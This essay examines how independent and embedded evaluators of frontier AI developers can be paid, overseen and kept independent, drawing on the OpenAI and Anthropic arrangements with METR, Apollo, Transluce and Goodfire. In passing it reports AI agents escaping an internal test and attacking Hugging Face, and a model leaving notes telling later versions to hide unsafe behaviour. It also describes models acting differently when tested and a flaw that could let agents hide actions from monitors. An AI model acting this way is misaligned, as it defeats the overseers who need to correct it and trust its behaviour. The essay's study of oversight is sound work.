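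*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system. Instead of letting these plants choose their auditors, the system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

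Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. The reform also cut the plants' pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

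Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, Duflo and colleagues could attribute these differences to the reform. They could not attribute them to the change in payment alone, since the reform also changed who chose the auditor and whether anyone checked the results. An auditor with a fixed fee and no one checking her work has no reason to please the plant's owners, but she also has little reason to take readings at the chimney.

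The mechanism probably applies to AI, since an evaluator who hopes for another contract has the same motive to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The effect is much less likely to be the same size. Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity against a numerical limit, so a second engineer could show that they were wrong. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a safeguard is "sufficient", and two honest auditors might disagree. This makes leniency harder to detect, so the problem could be worse in AI. But AI evaluators may also care more about their reputation, because a few readers follow their work closely.

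Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified auditors. Repeat checks are more practical. An overseer could give a second auditor the same access and compare the two reports, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. It would only need to do this occasionally, as long as auditors couldn't predict when.

#### Other ways to pay

Auditors outside AI are commonly limited in how much they can earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the firm's fees, as a safeguard. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven for 10%. METR's list of safety frameworks includes only twelve companies, so a specialist auditor would have to serve most of the industry or find other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

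Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate findings, but mainly about losses they might have to cover, and a catastrophe could be too large for any insurer. A levy looks affordable, since yearly AAL-2 audits of twelve companies would cost $12 million at $1 million each. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would already require someone other than the audited company to pay.

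Changing who pays evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers for access. They need a developer's permission to see its next model, and they might lose that access if they publish a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie add that some evaluators hold shares in AI companies or may later want jobs there. A central fund would do little about these problems, so auditors would also need a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and rules on shareholdings and job moves.

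### Auditing against a hollow standard

Even an honest and well-paid auditor can check a company only against some standard. Now that xAI has replaced its limit on dishonesty with its own judgement of each risk, a compliance reviewer could find it fully compliant just by confirming that it had made those judgements. Readers might then take the result as evidence that xAI's models were safe, although the reviewer had established only that xAI considered them safe.

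Existing law sets few substantive standards. Brundage and colleagues note that it generally requires companies only to have some safety policy. Ratings by Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could promise much more, but an auditor has no authority to make them do so.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which considers whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. They also propose that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check. This would help readers interpret the findings, since a company that had kept twenty commitments might have made thirty others that nobody could test.

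An audit against a company's own promises can show whether the company keeps its word, which is what operational credibility means, so the objection that it certifies nothing is slightly overstated. A company that breaks even vague promises deserves less trust. But the auditor should name the standard in the same sentence as the verdict, so that readers don't mistake consistency for safety.

A more ambitious remedy is to have someone other than the company set the standard, so that companies can't pass by promising little. The nonprofit Fathom has proposed that the government set the safety outcomes and license independent organisations to verify them. Developers who joined would gain some protection from lawsuits.

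Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market for independent AI audits would reward verifiers for being quick and cheap. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for a bad rating would come years later and was unlikely to threaten their survival.

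This is a convincing objection to letting developers pick their verifier, and the results from Gujarat support it. It is less convincing against independent standards, because the standard and the choice of verifier are separate parts of the plan, and a government could write the standard and also assign the verifier. The harder problem is writing a standard for risks that nobody can yet measure reliably.

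### Audits as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits had spread partly because they reassure people, whether or not they improve anything. Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then builds systems that auditors can easily inspect, and both sides can be satisfied while the work changes little.

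This could happen at an AI developer with the five controls for keeping a safety case accurate. A reviewer can quickly confirm that staff met after each release. Finding out whether they noticed anything at the meeting takes much longer, and the company has little reason to pay for the extra time. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, but they see a tension in any remedy, because rigid rules encourage auditors to follow a checklist and loose ones let companies shop around for the auditor with the most convenient method.

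They borrow part of their answer from computer security, where companies hire testers to break in by any route they can find. An auditor with that freedom would have had a good chance of finding Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic, while one with a checklist might have missed it after confirming that Anthropic had a policy on filters and testing only the filter that customers use.

The other part is an overseer for the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors after the White House agreement. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise financial auditors. The nonprofit would write standards subject to government approval, inspect completed audits, and withdraw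 the credentials of auditors who did bad work. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold many of its board seats.

An overseer of this kind would address the weakness that Scholl describes, because a lenient auditor could lose its business within a year or two instead of a decade. It would also be well placed to order the surprise repeat audits. But Power's criticism applies to overseers too, since an inspector can check an auditor's paperwork as mechanically as the auditor checked the company's. Brundage and colleagues admit that, more than twenty years after the reforms, financial auditing still has conflicts of interest and tends to focus on procedure.

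An overseer could reduce that danger by judging auditors on what they miss. Whenever a developer disclosed a serious lapse, the overseer could check whether the auditor had access to the evidence during the last audit, and publish the answer. In Gujarat, too, the repeat measurements revealed how many plants were over the limit, after auditors had filed reports that looked in order.

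## Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models before deployment. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the interface that customers' software uses (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

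Such a test can show what a model does when a tester gives it a task, but not how the company trained the model, how staff used it before release, or who decided it was safe. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

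Apollo gives three reasons why late tests miss so much. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, such as by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Models can also sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result.

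While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone with the training records could read these instructions, while an outsider with only the finished model would have to provoke the behaviour in a test that the model might recognise.

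An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has continuing access to its internal systems, records or staff. Much of the evidence missing from the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, such as early drafts, test dates and model versions, is the kind she could look up or ask a colleague about.

She also needs enough time to use her access. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack but spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

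### What the two companies pledged

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and pledged that Anthropic would do so. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

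Altman's phrase doesn't specify which kind of employee he meant, and a researcher who trains models sees far more than someone in sales. METR suggested a better standard in October, writing that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Such an employee could presumably also read internal messages, ask any colleague who might know the answer, and follow up on anything suspicious.

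OpenAI first said on 22 September that it would let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. On 9 October, while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

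### The argument over control of publication

Reuters reported in mid-October that, during the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival. According to the Reuters story carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

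The companies' fear is reasonable but hard to accommodate. The details of how a company rewards its model during training may be among its most valuable secrets, but they are also the best evidence of whether the training encouraged the model to deceive people. An evaluator who can't publish any of these details may have to ask readers to trust her conclusion.

On 14 October, METR published proposals for how developers should treat evaluators. Developers would let evaluators interview staff privately and publish their assessments promptly, and would be open about redactions and limits on access.

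Each of these requests addresses a way an evaluation could go wrong even with excellent access. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is broken may not say so in front of her manager. A company that can delay a report until a new model has replaced the one it covers can make the report nearly useless. Readers who don't know what access an evaluator was denied may take "we found no problem" to cover the whole company.

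METR also proposed assessing alignment by having evaluators try to establish the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's agents. The evaluators would need the developer's training code and simulation tools.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

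METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted text. This is a clear improvement on the reviews of early 2026, when Anthropic could have blocked METR's publications.

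METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has a system of three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
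- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators of the most advanced models should have relevant expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the condition on freedom to publish, although Anthropic said it would consider widening them after the review.

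Judging by the announced terms, Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, though with only one evaluator. The main exception is the ban on sharing information about model architecture with the evaluator. Anthropic's risk staff may well have this information, and an evaluator sometimes needs it too, because a change in architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Nothing in the announced terms would oblige Anthropic to continue that access if METR published something very damaging.

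### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. The resources it listed included source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (unfinished versions of models). The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where tests of finished models are weakest.

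OpenAI connected the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, the companies' September pledge on outside assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that it was backing away from that pledge.

#### Apollo Research and the attestation rule

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the systems that control it, or those of its successors. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims for Apollo to test:

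1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators set out to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Readers can then see exactly what the evaluator concluded about each claim. But an evaluator may have no mandate to pursue a problem that none of the claims covers.

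Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and study the relevant code and data, including the model's reasoning and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's team can discuss confidential matters only with authorised OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations must go on record. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

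An attestation rule also applies to what employees tell Apollo, which can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an authorised engineer mentions that one of the company's monitors was switched off for three weeks in August. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for a three-week gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

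There is a good case for the rule, because people often misremember or pass on rumours. A company's formal confirmation is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, because they can hold the company to it later.

But the rule gives OpenAI considerable control over the kind of evidence that companies normally find hardest to control. Apollo could instead prove the point from records, but OpenAI has a large say in which records Apollo sees. If Apollo asked for attestation, OpenAI would also learn that someone had talked, and the short list of authorised staff and the record of their formal conversations would help OpenAI work out who.

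OpenAI's refusals will be informative only if they are rare. If the company declined ten harmless requests because nobody had time to check them, readers could infer nothing from an eleventh refusal. Apollo could show how rare refusals are by publishing the number of requests alongside the number of refusals.

#### Transluce

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. It is examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week pilot, due to start in early December.

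Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, but Transluce does not accept payment.

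If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This is a valuable protection because people with authority over the company will know what the public version leaves out.

Transluce's public reporting on OpenAI will leave out quite a lot. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so without results on internal models, the public will not see the part of the work that only an embedded evaluator could do. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but has not settled the details.

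#### METR and Goodfire

METR agreed in principle to two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The second covers OpenAI's monitoring system. In a footnote, OpenAI said that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

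Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

#### The arrangements compared

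| Arrangement | Access | Choice of questions | Private interviews | Publication | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools on a par with the risk teams', except for three excluded categories | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | No veto, but redactions in set categories | Yes, including a view on whether redactions were justified |
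| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records | Four agreed claims | Authorised staff only, with formal conversations on record | Two reports, with redactions and the attestation rule | Yes, including refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved staff only | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Yes, including refused requests |
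| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR sets priorities within the run | Unclear | After redaction | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Some findings, as the work proceeds | Unclear |

As announced, none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company's leaders follow the Preparedness Framework. Transluce might notice that a safety case was missing or late, but its task is to assess the alignment tests. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so METR could in principle ask who approved a release and on what evidence.

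### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Within a day of the announcement, critics said OpenAI had offered much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none had access to the company's internal Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she mocked the idea of an "employee" who may discuss the company's information only with approved colleagues. She argued that evaluators need employees to point out their blind spots.

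Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had a dispute with the company, but he knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

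The critics are right that OpenAI had not kept the promise by early December. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it has no obvious reason to understate what OpenAI gave it. The lack of industry standards is a weak excuse, because Altman chose the standard himself, and METR and Anthropic had both shown in October what it might mean. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

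OpenAI's caution about security is easier to defend. Giving four organisations full access to its Slack would increase the risk of leaks, and a company might sensibly begin with narrow pilots. Its programme also has one advantage over Anthropic's, since several groups with different methods may catch problems that a single evaluator would miss. But OpenAI could have run narrow pilots with several groups without Altman promising "employee-like access" before he knew whether the company could give it.

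OpenAI has made more concessions on disclosure. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a pilot review at the company, but the terms did not let them independently disclose redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had both secured the right to tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

The right to report that a company refused a request can change what a report means. "We found no attempts at subversion" is much more reassuring than "We found none in the one model we examined, and OpenAI declined our request for records on the others." Readers need the longer version to know how far to trust the result. However, reporting a refusal doesn't reveal what the missing records contain, and evaluators who hope to be invited back may be reluctant to do it.

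### The December dispute with Apollo

Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step, but had also said the terms fell short of Apollo's own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company was planning. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa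 por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Chen confirmed that the access centred on one large training run, and Meinke objected that one run was too little. Their accounts differ mainly on whether that access was the whole offer or the start of a larger one.

One run would probably let Apollo say something useful about its first claim, on the incentives created by training, though only for that model. It would also help with the fourth claim, because Apollo could check whether monitors detected suspicious reasoning during the run. It would hardly help with the third, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. For that, Apollo needs records of what staff asked the models to do and what the models did, across more than one model and over a decent length of time.

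In a memo, researchers at Nightingale similarly judged the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Such a report would be honest, but OpenAI could still point out that it had given an independent assessor access, and few people would read far enough to learn that the assessor could not answer the question.

Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo could settle much of the argument by publishing a dated list of its own requests and OpenAI's answers, which would show whether OpenAI refused access or Apollo complained before asking.

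### What evaluators have found so far

The reports from OpenAI's November agreements are still to come, and nobody has given a date for Apollo's. But METR and Redwood published results from their summer pilot on 22 October. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

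The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

Some of the secrecy was sensible, since describing a flaw in detail could help someone exploit it. The findings still bear directly on OpenAI's credibility, because in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the company had pointed to its monitoring of internal use, while conceding that the monitoring had limits. Two outsiders took about three weeks to find further weaknesses that comparing published documents would not have revealed. A second visit to test the fixes would be an easy way for OpenAI to show that it had acted on the findings.

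METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research produced a more alarming result. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more convincing than if it had confirmed what they already believed.

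The October agreement was probably not the only reason for this report. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her colleagues had been working on it for "the last few months", so they had probably started before Anthropic announced the new terms.

Inside access visibly changed the result. Mowshowitz thought that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the overall rate of progress had hardly changed, but could not defend that view once Anthropic's internal models were included. METR could not have published the evidence from those internal models under a rule like the one OpenAI set for Transluce.

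Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which is arguably the most important question in the report. An analysis of what might slow research doesn't obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture, but it could easily reveal something about architecture or about the company's computing power, which Anthropic also regards as commercially sensitive. Cases like this determine whether the agreed categories are as narrow as Anthropic described them. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

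Cotra also compared the report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own judgement, not a formal finding of the investigation, but it rested on evidence from inside the company. In February, Anthropic had answered a similar question mainly by surveying its own staff.

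## How evaluators and safety nonprofits earn trust themselves

Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic have to trust METR, so evaluators deserve the same scrutiny as developers. Evaluators also claim, for example, that no company pays them or that they publish what they find, and an outsider can ask what evidence supports each claim.

METR's staff, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some observers concluded that METR was overseeing the companies that made them. In 2024, METR corrected them, saying it "should not be considered to have 'audited'" either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a release. For GPT-4, it could neither train the model further nor test the final version.

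The correction made METR look less important, which is a good reason to believe it. It also shows that an evaluator can lack independence even when it takes no fee. METR had not accepted payment for running evaluations, but the companies controlled what it saw and what it could say.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on the company it assesses. Its access is independent if the company can't revoke it after an unwelcome finding. Its staff are independent if they hold no stake in the company and aren't hoping for a job there. It is editorially independent if it decides what to publish and when.

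METR's position is strongest on money. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than its earlier rule. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. That condition would have let METR receive 45% of its income from people at the companies it evaluated.

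Readers can only partly check the current claim. American charities publish tax returns that show how much they received, but the public versions can leave out donors' names. METR names many of its supporters, and an outside accountant could confirm that none of the others falls under the ban.

METR accepts free tokens, the units developers use to price access to their models. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR had not noticed, partly because its own experiments are so large and partly because it had no bill to pay. It could probably afford to buy many of these tokens, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But only a developer can provide access to its unreleased models.

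The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern has some basis. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic and gains if the company does well. He has also spent years funding people who warn about AI, so any influence he has could push METR in either direction. Donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer alarming results, and refusing company money doesn't reduce their influence.

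METR also has an intellectual stake in what it assesses. It introduced the idea behind safety frameworks, so it is partly judging its own idea when it reviews how well they work.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The following month, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

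Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also prepared a set of about fifty problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

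Epoch's main fault was accepting a restriction on disclosing OpenAI's funding, rather than taking the money, since someone had to pay the mathematicians. The restriction kept Epoch from naming its funder in November, when readers could have taken the funding into account and contributors could have decided whether to take part.

This kind of secrecy is more damaging when tests are private, because readers can't inspect the questions and depend on the tester's account of who has seen them. Keeping the questions private stops models from learning the answers in training, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that the firms running such tests may have conflicts of interest because AI developers are also their clients.

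The withheld solutions were a better remedy than the apology because they let Epoch compare results on problems OpenAI could have studied with results on problems it could not. In April 2025, Epoch also ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Customers learned that the model they could use scored well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap does not show that OpenAI had misused the problems, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the problem set.

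### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations.

Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which they formed in December 2025 to help large customers adopt Claude. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could therefore lose consulting work as well as its evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict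 as both auditor and consultant to Enron.

On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and an evaluator should not accept any reward that depends on its findings or "have other significant commercial business" with the developers. Accenture fails the last condition on any ordinary reading. Its fee alone might have been acceptable, because the minimum conditions that The Straits Times quotes do not forbid a fixed payment.

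Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm's experience of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations. It said it was paying for the work because of its "importance and urgency", but thought that pooled or government sources should provide the money in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture can also work for other developers, and that Anthropic planned to add more evaluators, including nonprofits using their own funds. Anthropic brought in METR a month later.

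Urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay an evaluator before a common fund exists, but a weaker reason to pay one that also sells Claude. Accenture's experience is a qualification, but much of it comes from the kind of business that creates the conflict of interest. Anthropic could reply, probably correctly, that few other firms can supply enough staff.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore has less reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival, but good reason to want businesses to trust both. It may do useful work on tests that someone else can repeat, such as attempts to get past a filter. It is a poor choice for judging whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, because leniency there is harder to detect.

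### What evaluators still depend on when nobody pays them

METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If one of the four declined to take part next time, no donor could replace the lost access.

Government money doesn't solve this either. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body, but the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving it early access to their models. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the administration lifted the block in autumn 2026.

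Researchers who test only released models can lose access too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* points out that leading developers' terms of service prohibit much outside safety research, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and that researchers who do such work risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour to protect this research.

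Developers can also influence what an unpaid evaluator publishes. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR received no payment for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 and approved the final text of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on developers based on private information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, except in official communications. This is reasonable because a careless denial from someone with inside knowledge can reveal a secret, but it restricts what some of the people who know most about the developers can say about them.

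Staff can also be a source of dependence. Barnes wrote that METR competes with frontier developers to hire the people it needs. Those people can later leave for the developers or for related businesses. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models. Readers who know about such moves can re-examine the earlier work of those who left, though a move is not evidence that the work was biased.

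Another problem is that OpenAI has the right to approve the Transluce staff who work on its pilot. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security risks. The company being assessed therefore helps decide which conflicts matter, and could use the same power to keep out a well-informed critic.

Transluce's Independence and Transparency Policy describes how it tries to preserve its independence. For this pilot, besides listing the access OpenAI refused, it will record its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators used the same standard, readers could compare the conditions at different developers without interpreting each announcement.

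### METR's security lapses

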